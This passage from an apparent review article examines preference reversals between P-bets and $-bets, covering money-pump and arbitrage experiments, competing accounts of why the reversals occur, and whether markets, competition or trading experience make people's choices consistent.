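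Subjects repeated the pricing task but made the choice only once, so their choices might have moved into line with their prices if they had repeated those too. Loomes and colleagues doubt this, because other studies have found that people who face many choices between gambles become more cautious, which would lead to more choices of the P-bet and therefore more standard reversals. Butler and Loomes asked 89 people to choose between the same two bets three times in one session, and 61, 68 and then 64 of them chose the P-bet.

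### Why one inconsistency faded and the other did not

Loomes and colleagues suggest that buying and selling prices differ partly because people bargain out of habit. In this kind of auction, bargaining can make them miss a good trade, and they can learn not to do it. People may also dislike parting with something they have just received, and this feeling may fade after they have planned to sell it several times.

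A subject cannot discover through either kind of learning that he has priced the $-bet too high relative to the P-bet. He may have started from the £18 prize and adjusted too little for the low chance of winning it, or he may have had only a vague idea of the bet's value and picked a figure from a wide range. In the sixth round, buyers still offered an average of £3.61 for the $-bet, more than its average payoff, and £2.75 for the P-bet, less than its average payoff. Their bids went uncorrected because they never had to compare the two bets in the auction.

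This result weakens the hope that markets protect people from money pumps. The gap between a person's buying and selling prices can stop a pump, and as it narrows, a trader can profit from a smaller reversal. Loomes and colleagues did not run a pump, but after six rounds their subjects reversed as often as before and had a smaller gap to protect them.

People may keep the protection if they see how the bets turn out. Lindsay (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion*, ran repeated markets for lotteries and varied whether he played them out after each round. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank only when he did not play them out. Loomes and colleagues' finding that the gap fades may therefore depend on leaving the bets unplayed.

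### When trading goes on for longer

Braga planned to test whether price-following or bad luck could explain Cox and Grether's results. One treatment would closely repeat their second-price auction. The other would use the second-to-last price as the market price. If markets make people rational, reversals should fade in both. If subjects follow prices or react to losing bets, reversals should persist or even increase in the second-to-last-price auction, because the market price is higher and fewer sellers are left to play the bet.

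He and two colleagues later tested the two explanations in two experiments with repeated auctions (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer 2009, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*). They found little support for price-following but strong support for sellers lowering their prices after a bad outcome. This counts against the explanation in the example of sellers A to E, although Cox and Grether had found signs of price-following in their auctions. The two effects are easy to confuse because a second-price auction both sets a low market price and leaves most sellers holding a bet that usually loses.

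Bad outcomes could have a strong effect with the classic bets. Someone who plays the $-bet four times has a 99% chance of losing at least once, compared with 11% for the P-bet. People who lower their price after a loss will therefore lower it much more often for the $-bet.

Braga and colleagues found that "just enough" exposure to the market eliminated the usual asymmetry, but that with further exposure most reversals became non-standard. They conclude that market experience changes behavior without generally making it consistent with standard theory.

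A simple rule would produce this pattern. Suppose a subject starts by pricing the $-bet at $5.50 and the P-bet at $3.50, and takes 50 cents off a bet's price whenever he plays it and loses. He loses with the $-bet about seven times in ten, so after about six plays its price has fallen to $3.50. If he prefers the P-bet, he has stopped reversing. But the price keeps falling with each loss, and after ten plays he asks for only about $2, well below the bet's average payoff. If he prefers the $-bet, he was consistent at the start and now reverses by about $1.50.

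Cox and Grether stopped after five rounds, when the two kinds of reversal were nearly balanced. Evidence from Braga and colleagues suggests that this balance may have been a temporary stage in the subjects' learning. A money pump would still work on subjects who had moved past it, with the trades in the opposite order.

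## What the losses changed: prices, choices or underlying preferences

Subjects who lost money to a pump reversed their preferences less often afterwards. What they learned depends on why they reversed in the first place, and economists and psychologists disagree about that. They may have had clear preferences and needed practice expressing them. They may have had no settled preferences and learned a new way of answering. Or they may have known what they wanted and become more careful once mistakes cost money.

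### Three accounts of a reversal

Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to discredit preference reversals in 1979, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. According to Kim and Hoffman, who summarise and quote it, the hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but at first have only a "limited awareness" of their surroundings and the consequences of their actions. Repeated choices, feedback and "sobering and refocusing experiences" allow them to reach rational choices. Losing money to a money pump is a sobering experience, so if Plott is right, it should help people become consistent.

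Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that the question affects how they form it. When people price a bet, they start from the top prize and adjust downward too little, which inflates the price of the $-bet. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to their chance of winning something. If neither answer reflects an existing ranking of the bets, losing money can't reveal one, but people can learn from their losses to set prices differently.

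Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz believe that people have stable preferences but sometimes report them wrongly. They call this "noisy maximization" and write that "preferences do not actually reverse" when it happens. They argue that subjects answer more coherently when they can use the outcomes of the bets to keep score, and more coherently still when the score is worth money.

None of these authors set out what a money pump should do, so the predictions in this table are inferences.

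| Account | Which answer a loss should change | Whether the change should last |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered preferences | Whichever answer was mistaken, which may differ from person to person | Yes, even in new tasks and after the trading stops |
| Constructed preferences | The answer that the trades make people think about, usually the price | As long as new questions prompt the same way of answering |
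| Stable preferences with error | Answers in whichever task produces more slips, with the average answer staying put | As long as slips remain costly |

Lichtenstein and Slovic's account easily explains why Cherry and colleagues' subjects lowered their $-bet prices but did not change their choices. Plott's account explains this too, if the subjects' original prices were the mistake.

### Wrong prices or circular choices

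Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) found a way to tell whether a reversal comes from a wrong price or from circular choices. Their subjects chose between the bets, priced them, and also chose between each bet and a sure sum of money.

Suppose a subject chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $3.50 and the $-bet at $5.50. If both prices are right, he should prefer the $-bet to a sure $3.75, and the $3.75 to the P-bet. His choices between each bet and the $3.75 show which price, if either, is wrong.

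| $-bet or $3.75? | P-bet or $3.75? | What explains the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $3.75 | Both prices are right, and his choices run in a circle |
| $3.75 | $3.75 | He overpriced the $-bet |
| $-bet | P-bet | He underpriced the P-bet |
| $3.75 | P-bet | He overpriced the $-bet and underpriced the P-bet |

Nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from overpriced $-bets. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) reports that circular choices accounted for perhaps another 5% to 10%. In the remaining quarter or so, subjects had underpriced the P-bet, with or without overpricing the $-bet.

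Circular choices can have a sensible motive. In regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden and, separately, Bell published in 1982, people especially dislike getting much less than the other option would have given them. Someone who takes $3.75 instead of the $-bet may miss out on $12.25, while someone who takes the P-bet instead of $3.75 can gain only 25 cents and may end up $4.75 worse off. The same person may therefore prefer the $-bet to $3.75, $3.75 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet.

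A trader could money-pump this person without asking him for any prices. The person would trade $3.75 for the $-bet, the $-bet for the P-bet, and the P-bet for $3.75. Because he prefers each new holding to the last, he would pay a few cents for every trade.

This trader could not pump someone who had only overpriced the $-bet. That person would rather keep his $3.75 than have the $-bet, so he would refuse the first trade. He loses money in an arbitrage experiment because the rules hold him to a price of $5.50, which he would not pay if the experimenter simply offered him the bet. His choices were consistent before he lost anything, since he prefers the $3.75 to the P-bet and the P-bet to the $-bet. If most people who reverse are like him, they have no circular preferences, and a pump mostly corrects their prices.

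Loomes and Pogrebna have two reservations about the 1990 experiment. Only the order of a subject's two prices affected his pay, so he could name $5.50 or $15 for the $-bet with the same result. That makes it risky to say that he overpriced it. The experimenters also fixed the sure sums in advance. If someone's choices form a cycle only for sums between $3.60 and $3.70, a test with $3.75 won't detect it.

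In 1990, Raphael Bostic and colleagues addressed the problem of fixed sums by adjusting the sum after each choice until they found how much each bet was worth to the subject. Reversals became rarer when they used these values in place of stated prices, but for two of four pairs standard reversals were still significantly more common than non-standard ones. They suspected that subjects had seen through the procedure and begun to think in terms of prices. When they disguised it with unrelated questions, the imbalance shrank further, though only 21 people took part.

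### Whether slips can explain the pattern

The random-error model, in which a person errs with probability r when choosing and s when pricing, also limits the expected rate of reversals. A reversal occurs when the person errs in exactly one of the two tasks, which happens with probability r + s − 2rs, regardless of the share of people who prefer the P-bet. If people are right more often than wrong in both tasks, this probability is below one half.

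Berg and colleagues also give a formula for p, the share of people who truly prefer the P-bet. Let a be the share of answers in which the subject both chose the P-bet and priced it higher, and d the same for the $-bet. Let b be the share of standard reversals and c the share of non-standard ones. Then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. The right side is 0.29 for Lichtenstein and Slovic's Experiment I and 0.27 for the unpaid experiments that Berg and colleagues pooled, so the model can't fit either. For the pooled data on paid subjects, the right side is 0.18 and the model has a solution, in which about 24% of people prefer the P-bet and subjects make errors in about 33% of their choices and 9% of their prices.

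Berg and colleagues say of some of these fits that no model could fit the data better. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the fit is perfect whenever the equations have a valid solution. The model has three unknowns (p, r and s), and only three of the four shares in the data can vary freely, since they add up to 100%.

The solution also conflicts with the money-pump results. It implies that paid subjects made far more mistakes in choosing than in pricing, and that many who chose the P-bet really preferred the $-bet. If so, losing money should have led them to switch their choices to the $-bet, but Cherry and colleagues' subjects did the opposite. The estimates are rough because they pool many experiments with different bets, but data from Grether and Plott's paid subjects alone give almost the same ones (32% and 8%).

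Loomes and Pogrebna tested the error account more directly by asking people the same questions several times. Someone who makes occasional errors should still answer correctly most of the time, so the errors should largely cancel out.

In their first experiment, 101 people chose eight times between a 70% chance of £15 (the P-bet) and a 30% chance of £40 (the $-bet). They also chose between each bet and nine sure sums from £4 to £12, four times for each sum, with other questions in between. Loomes and Pogrebna inferred how much a person valued each bet from how often he took it over the money. Someone who took it in 16 of the 36 choices, for example, valued it at about £7.50. They then compared these values with each person's usual choice between the bets and found that only ten people reversed. Nine of the ten reversed in the standard direction, but the two values never differed by more than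 £1.50.

The second experiment, with 184 people, also collected stated values. Subjects moved a slider to the sum at which they started to prefer the money to the bet, and the random-price procedure provided the incentive. The instructions didn't mention buying, selling or prices. Each person valued each bet four times, and Loomes and Pogrebna used the median of the four answers.

| | P-bet: 80% chance of £12 | $-bet: 25% chance of £50 |
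|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | £9.60 | £12.50 |
| Average value inferred from choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average stated value | £8.87 | £18.32 |

With values inferred from choices, 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the standard direction. With stated values, the same 184 people made 117 standard reversals and one non-standard one. (The sure sums stopped at £11, which must have pulled down the inferred value of the $-bet for people who liked it very much, but not by anything like £12.)

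Slips can't explain this, because they could produce reversals in at most half of the cases, and the actual share was 64% even though each person's answers already summarized several attempts. Of the 184, 85 chose the P-bet all eight times but stated a value for the $-bet above £12, the most the P-bet could pay.

The experimenters paid for only one of a large number of decisions, so each question had little money riding on it. If this had led people to make errors, as the error account could suggest, their stated values should have been erratic, but they were quite regular. People who gave high values for one $-bet also gave high values for the other (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place in the order).

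The results also fit poorly with Plott's hypothesis. If each person had one underlying value for the $-bet and only inflated it when stating a price, those whose choices implied higher values should also have stated higher prices, but the correlation was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and valuing involve different mental processes, and they decline to say which reveals a person's true preference.

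### Changing the units of the answer

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, also tested the error account, by changing what subjects had to name. Each of the 60 subjects made 90 decisions, one of which counted for money. In the usual task, subjects named a cash price for a gamble. In the alternative, they received an amount of cash and named the lowest chance of winning a prize, such as $12, for which they would give up the cash. The computer then drew a chance at random, as the random-price selling procedure does with prices, and subjects exchanged their cash for the gamble if the drawn chance was higher than the one they had named.

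Collins and James compared the results with a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which people have stable preferences but their answers vary randomly around those preferences. They estimated each subject's attitude to risk and tendency to err, then used these estimates to calculate how often the subject should reverse.

| | Cash prices | Chances of winning |
|---|---|---|
| All reversals, observed | 47.7% | 27.3% |
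| All reversals, predicted | 40.9% | 32.5% |
| Standard / non-standard, observed | 45.0% / 2.7% | 17.0% / 10.3% |
| Standard / non-standard, predicted | 20.6% / 20.3% | 22.9% / 9.6% |

With cash prices, the model came fairly close to the total number of reversals. It also predicted that the two kinds would be equally common, but nearly all were standard. It did much better when subjects answered with probabilities instead of prices. That result is a fair test only of the totals, because Collins and James built the later choices from the subjects' own answers, so each pair of bets could produce only one kind of reversal.

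Slips seem to cause some reversals, and naming a sum of money seems to cause the rest. This fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's idea that a question about money draws attention to the prize.

A subject's estimated attitude to risk in one task did not predict his attitude in another (the correlations were slightly below zero), though his tendency to err did carry over (correlations between 0.35 and 0.64). This matters for what a pump could uncover, because Plott's hypothesis and the error account both assume that a single attitude to risk underlies all of a person's answers. Plott could reply that these subjects had not yet had enough practice to discover theirs, but they made 90 decisions, which is much more practice than Chu and Chu's subjects had.

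Collins and James also warn against treating fewer reversals as a sign of better judgment. When subjects gave their answers as probabilities, the answers agreed better with their choices, but the subjects more often ranked a gamble above another with the same prize and better odds. The arbitrage studies mostly counted reversals, and that count alone would miss this error.

### People who know that they are unsure

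In these models, errors are accidents, but people may also vary their answers because they know they can't decide. Shi (2025) measured this in *Preference Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis at Radboud University, in an experiment first published with three co-authors in 2024.

The bets were a 70% chance of ¥24 and a 25% chance of ¥80. Subjects chose between a bet and a series of sure sums, and each time they could pay a small fee to pick an option or let the computer pick one at random for free. A subject who clearly preferred the bet or the money would pay the fee, but one who found them about equally good had no reason to. The sums for which a subject let the computer choose therefore show the range in which he was unsure what the bet was worth. Subjects also chose between the two bets nine times.

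Most subjects left some decisions to the computer. Shi and her co-authors used each person's uncertainty to simulate the experiment a million times. When they assumed the same uncertainty for choosing and valuing, the simulations did not reproduce the number of reversals or the predominance of standard ones. When they estimated it separately for each task, the simulations matched both well. In another chapter, Shi applied models of unconscious error to the same data and to Loomes and Pogrebna's, and again found that one pattern of error could not account for both choices and valuations.

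A person with this kind of uncertainty could cut his price for the $-bet after a loss, say from ¥25 to ¥10, without having learned anything about the bet.

### Watching the bets beforehand

Kim and Hoffman's subjects made fewer standard reversals after watching the bets played out, without being money-pumped, though standard reversals remained more common than non-standard ones. The experiment used the classic pair of bets and had 77 subjects. Before making any decisions, 42 of them watched the experimenter play each bet ten times by drawing balls from a bingo cage, and wrote down the results. The other 35 went straight to the decisions.

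| | Watched the bets first | Did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reversals, as a share of P-bet choices | 7 of 26 (27%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Non-standard reversals, as a share of $-bet choices | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Average price of the P-bet among those who chose it | $5.16 | $3.94 |
| Average price of the $-bet among those who chose the P-bet | $4.41 | $4.26 |

(The reversal rates leave out subjects who gave both bets the same price.)

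Standard reversals were half as common among subjects who had watched, though with groups this small, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Exposure to the bets can apparently produce some of the effect that the arbitrage studies attributed to losses.

Subjects who chose the P-bet after watching priced it higher than other subjects did, at an average of $5.16, although it never pays more than $4. They did not price the $-bet lower. Part of the high average comes from a few confused answers that Kim and Hoffman recorded as $9.99, but they report that their general findings hold without those subjects. They suggest that watching reduced an exaggerated fear of the P-bet's 1-in-36 chance of a loss, which might explain a price closer to $4 but not one above it.

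Some subjects may have used the price to show how much they liked the bet, as the student in Lichtenstein's interview did when he named 400 points. If so, watching made their prices consistent with their choices without teaching them what the P-bet was worth.

### What the arbitrage studies did not measure

To tell the three accounts apart, an experimenter would need to measure each bet's value to a subject without using the price that the pump penalises. Neither Braga's review of the 1985 and 1990 studies nor the abstract of the 2003 study mentions such a measurement. Loomes and Pogrebna's repeated choices between a bet and sure sums would provide one if subjects made them before losing any money, again afterwards, and again some weeks later, when nobody would trade with them. A control group would answer the same questions without any trades.

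| Account | Value inferred from choices, after the losses | Stated prices, after the losses | Some weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered preferences | Settles at one figure | Move to that figure | The two still agree |
| Constructed preferences | Stays much as it was | Fall, mainly for long shots | Prices may rise again if the questions look different |
| Stable preferences with error | Same average, less scatter | Same average, less scatter | The scatter returns |

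A money-pump experiment could use Shi's method to test whether the losses narrowed the range of sums a person was unsure about, as Plott's hypothesis implies, or only moved the person's price within that range.

The size of the price cut would also be informative. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, the average stated value was £18.32 for the $-bet and £8.87 for the P-bet. A subject with those values who chose the P-bet would stop losing money once he priced the $-bet below £8.87, but his choices might imply that the $-bet was worth only £6.55 to him. If he cut his price to £8.80 and stayed there, he had probably learned how to satisfy the experimenter. If he kept cutting to about £6.55, though he didn't need to do so to avoid losses, his price had begun to match his choices.

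## Whether people face this kind of exploitation outside the laboratory

Subjects in the arbitrage experiments had agreed in advance to honor their answers. The experimenter knew all their choices and prices, and Chu and Chu's subjects lost their money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss. A trader outside the laboratory rarely has these advantages. He has to discover that someone's choices and prices are inconsistent, learn the prices at which that person would really trade, and persuade them to make three trades in a row that obviously cost them money.

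### Confidence tricks and the people who ignore them

Loomes and colleagues argue that people usually meet a transparent money pump only in a confidence trick. They doubt that people escape these tricks by having consistent preferences. A simple rule, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, probably protects them better. Professional arbitrageurs help to set market prices, but this affects ordinary consumers only indirectly.

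Some economists, Plott among them, have argued that anomalies such as preference reversals are unimportant in repeated markets because they fade with experience. Loomes and colleagues object that part of the evidence for this comes from arbitrage experiments, which used money pumps that most people never face in a market. In their own repeated auctions, where nobody traded against inconsistent subjects, reversals did not become rarer.

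A man who ignores strangers' offers can keep inconsistent preferences without being exploited. He may still choose the P-bet over the $-bet while pricing the P-bet at $3.50 and the $-bet at $5.50, but nobody can take the $2 difference from him. He also misses good offers, and he may never notice that his choices and prices disagree.

Someone whose choices run in a circle can also protect himself by thinking ahead. Suppose he has $3.75 and knows that a trader will offer to swap his cash for the $-bet, then the $-bet for the P-bet, then the P-bet for the original cash, charging 5 cents per swap. He prefers each new holding to the last. He can foresee that if he took the P-bet, he would also accept the last swap and end up with $3.60, having paid 15 cents in fees. He would rather keep the $-bet, so he makes only the first swap and pays 5 cents for a bet he prefers to the cash.

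Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump but describes another sequence of offers in which the same backward reasoning leads to self-defeating behavior. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson also argues, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), that some pumps work on people who use foresight. These arguments are about what rationality requires, so they don't depend on whether anyone would ever run such a pump. A swindler would need to know his victim's exact preferences and control the order of the offers.

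In *On money pumps* (2001), Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement called maximal opportunism, roughly that a person doesn't stay safe just by refusing worthwhile trades. They show that someone can meet both requirements while violating all the standard consistency assumptions. But if two further conditions hold along with maximal opportunism, the person's choices must follow a single ranking and satisfy the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom.

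The man with circular choices could protect himself by refusing any swap that would return him to something he held before, with less money. This rule is not taken from their paper. If he starts with $3.75, he swaps it for the $-bet, swaps that for the P-bet, and stops. If he starts with the $-bet, he swaps it for the P-bet, swaps that for $3.75, and stops. No ranking of the three options explains both results, but no trader can lead him through the full cycle.

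### When traders compete for the same person

Competition among traders may protect inconsistent people from exploitation. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, analyze a competitive economy in which people trade over time and may be wrong about how they will behave later. Their preferences can take any form as long as they are time-separable, meaning that the satisfaction from each period's consumption adds up. They prove that in competitive equilibrium nobody falls victim to a Dutch book, a series of trades that leaves a person with strictly less than they started with. A monopolist could exploit some of the same people.

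Suppose a man will receive $200 on Tuesday and $100 on Wednesday. On Monday, he cares equally about his spending on the two days, but on Tuesday he cares twice as much about Tuesday's spending as about Wednesday's. His satisfaction from each day's spending grows with the logarithm of the amount. A monopolist can offer him, on Monday and again on Tuesday, the least favorable exchange he will accept. Competing traders undercut one another until they exchange a dollar on one day for a dollar on the other.

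| | Tuesday's money | Wednesday's money |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $200 | $100 |
| Monopolist, after Monday's trade | $141 | $141 |
| Monopolist, after Tuesday's trade | $178 | $89 |
| Competing traders, after Monday's trade | $150 | $150 |
| Competing traders, after Tuesday's trade | $200 | $100 |

The monopolist leaves him $22 poorer on Tuesday and $11 poorer on Wednesday. When traders compete, he undoes on Tuesday what he did on Monday and loses nothing. His plans still conflict as much as before, but no loss has drawn his attention to the conflict. If competition generally works this way, it protects inconsistent people from losses that might have taught them to be consistent.

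The theorem concerns spending over time, not bets, but competition could similarly protect people whose preferences reverse. If several traders knew that someone would pay $5.50 for the classic $-bet, they would undercut one another until it cost about $3.85, its average payoff. Other traders would bid the P-bet up to about $3.86. The person could then buy the $-bet, swap it for the P-bet and sell that without losing money, while still believing the $-bet was worth $5.50.

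This protection weakens when trading is costly. Yariv and Laibson's 2004 version of the paper finds that Dutch books then become plausible, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behavior. If each trade costs $5, the man in the example pays $10 to end up where he began. He would not have made the trade on Monday if he had foreseen that he would reverse it on Tuesday.

Some economists doubt that competition protects consumers well in practice. The usual argument that it does is that firms compete hardest for the customers whose mistakes are most profitable, and so offer them attractive deals. In a 2012 volume from Konkurrensverket, Sweden's competition authority, Paul Heidhues, Botond Köszegi and Takeshi Murooka argue that this protection has severe limitations and that consumers may still need active policies to protect them.

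People can also lose money in a market where nobody knows their preferences. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who ask a previous buyer how a lottery turned out and buy a ticket if it went well. Suppose a ticket costs $9 and pays $10 half the time. Half of the people who ask will meet a winner who is $1 ahead, so they will buy a ticket, even though buyers lose $4 on average.

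Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. In their 2006 working paper, they add that the market limits how much these people can lose. A buyer who loses may learn little, because he can see someone else do well and blame bad luck. In a money-pump experiment, by contrast, a subject is certain to lose, and nobody else who gave the same answers does better.

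### A gift of sports cards

The best evidence that ordinary markets make people consistent comes from sports cards, which American collectors buy, sell and trade at shows. Loomes and colleagues cite a 2003 study by the economist John List, which found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. But experience had not removed every inconsistency, because List's 2002 study, which they also cite, found that even professional dealers showed the "more is less" effect. In this effect, people value a set of goods less than just part of that set.

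List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, gave some children a reason to start trading and tested whether their choices became more consistent. They recruited 277 children and teenagers at a shopping mall that held sports-card shows. Each participant picked a favorite combination of juice boxes and bags of chips from each of 11 sheets, then received the combination they had picked on one of them.

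They counted violations of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a standard test of whether choices could come from a single ranking. Suppose a boy picks three juices over one juice and two bags of chips on one sheet, but on another picks one juice and two bags of chips over three juices and a bag of chips. If he acted on both choices, a trader could swap with him repeatedly and gain a bag of chips each round.

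In November 2000, the 58 children who had come for the card show averaged 1.74 violations, while the 219 who were at the mall for other reasons averaged about 4.5. This difference doesn't prove that trading made children more consistent, because more consistent children may be drawn to trading. List and Millimet therefore gave 110 of the 219 about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, choosing them by the hour of their visit, and told them that dealers at the show would be interested. The other 109 received nothing. The two groups started with almost the same average number of violations (4.47 and 4.46).

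Seven months later, List and Millimet repeated the test with gum and candy bars. Only 104 of the 277 came back.

| Group | Children who returned | Average change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Received cards and traded | 40 | −1.93 |
| Received cards and never traded | 2 | +5.00 |
| Received nothing and stayed out of the market | 23 | +0.09 |
| Received nothing but traded anyway | 8 | −4.00 |
| Already in the market | 31 | −0.45 |

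List and Millimet compare the 40 children who received cards and traded to the 23 who received nothing and stayed out of the market. Violations fell by about two more in the first group than in the second, a difference that would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The children had traded cards but were tested on snacks, so a habit specific to the card market couldn't have helped them.

But the experimenters controlled who received cards, not who traded. The comparison leaves out the eight children who entered the market on their own, and they improved the most. Violations fell by 1.60 among all the children who received cards and by 0.97 among all those who didn't. The difference of about 0.6 is small relative to the variation among the children and could easily be due to chance.

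List and Millimet also estimated the effect of trading using only the variation in trading that the gifts caused, and found no significant effect. They prefer their other estimates, in which trading reduced the number of violations by about 1.3, because a statistical test showed no sign that the decision to trade had biased those estimates. A similar test on the change in violations, however, did show signs of bias. They adjusted for the children who didn't return, but more than 60% were missing, so the results depend heavily on that adjustment.

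The amount of trading also seemed to matter. Of the 40, the 19 who became regular traders committed an average of 3.58 fewer violations, while the 21 who only sold or swapped their gifts committed 0.43 fewer. The children chose whether to continue trading, so the regular traders may have improved for other reasons.

List and Millimet suggest that the children learned because the card market contains many arbitrageurs, and people who trade there find out that their instincts lose them money. This is close to claiming that exploitation makes people consistent. However, List and Millimet report no case in which a dealer profited from a child's contradictory choices, and the children may have learned by comparing prices, haggling or watching other people trade.

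List and Millimet also tested whether inconsistent buyers distort market prices. They ran one market for each combination of experience and consistency, and in each, twelve of the children, aged 12 to 14, bought cards from twelve dealers. The cards showed the baseball player Ben Oglivie with a moustache drawn on, which made them worthless outside the experiment. The experimenters privately told each child the most that a card was worth to him and each dealer the least that he should accept, and each trader kept the difference between this figure and the price. Standard theory predicted a price of $13 to $14.

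| Buyers | Average price, period 1 | Average price, period 5 | Buyers' / sellers' profit, period 1 | Buyers' / sellers' profit, period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, few violations | $16.75 | $14.00 | $3.00 / $25.00 | $12.00 / $19.00 |
| No experience, many violations | $18.00 | $13.71 | $1.00 / $18.00 | $15.00 / $16.00 |
| Experienced, few violations | $11.50 | $13.13 | $5.00 / $4.00 | $21.00 / $14.00 |
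| Experienced, many violations | $14.75 | $13.07 | $7.00 / $8.00 | $20.50 / $15.50 |

Inexperienced buyers did badly at first whether or not their earlier choices had been consistent. By the fifth period, prices were close to the prediction in all four markets. Buyers whose earlier choices had often been inconsistent had stopped overpaying, though nobody had made their choices between snacks more consistent.

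### Arbitrage between related assets

Traders can also bring prices into line by profiting from the gaps between them. Duan and Hanaki tested this in *An experimental analysis on cross-asset arbitrage opportunity* (2024, revised 2026) by allowing arbitrage in some laboratory markets and blocking it in others.

Groups of 14 students at Osaka University traded two shares over ten periods. Each period, an A-share paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, and a B-share always paid 24 cents more than the A-share. At the start, a B-share should therefore cost 240 cents more. If A-shares sold for 250 cents and B-shares for 520, a trader could sell a B-share, buy an A-share and keep the 270-cent difference. He would give up 240 cents in dividends over the ten periods, so he would gain 30 cents without risk.

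In eight groups, every student could trade both shares. In the other eight, each student could trade only one, so nobody could arbitrage between them. Prices deviated from their correct relationship by about 6% on average when students could arbitrage and 11% when they couldn't. The deviation shrank with practice in both conditions. Among students who couldn't arbitrage, it fell from about 16% in the first set of ten periods to 9% in the third.

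The evidence for an effect of arbitrage is fairly weak. The difference is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.027) but not quite in a two-sided one (p = 0.054), and Duan and Hanaki had originally planned two-sided tests and a different measure. They also excluded one group with unusually large price gaps from the arbitrage condition. Including that group raises the condition's average gap to almost 9%.

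In 2025, Duan and Hanaki added eight groups in which students could trade only one kind of share but could also trade an unrelated good. They wanted to check whether students who couldn't arbitrage had mispriced the shares because they had too little else to do. Students in the new groups traded far fewer shares, and the average gap was 10%, not significantly different from the gap in either original condition. Duan and Hanaki acknowledge that this result doesn't strengthen their explanation.

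One example from outside the laboratory is Bitcoin, which in 2021 cost over 20% more on Korean exchanges than on American ones because capital controls made it hard for arbitrageurs to close the gap.

A trader can profit from this kind of arbitrage without finding someone with inconsistent preferences or showing him the inconsistency. In Duan and Hanaki's markets, about 18% of transactions belonged to pairs in which a student bought one share and sold the other for a guaranteed profit. The figure ranged from zero to 41% across markets. In a similar experiment by Charness and Neugebauer, which Duan and Hanaki also discuss, such trades closed only about 1% of the price gaps, and trades by people who weren't arbitraging closed the rest.
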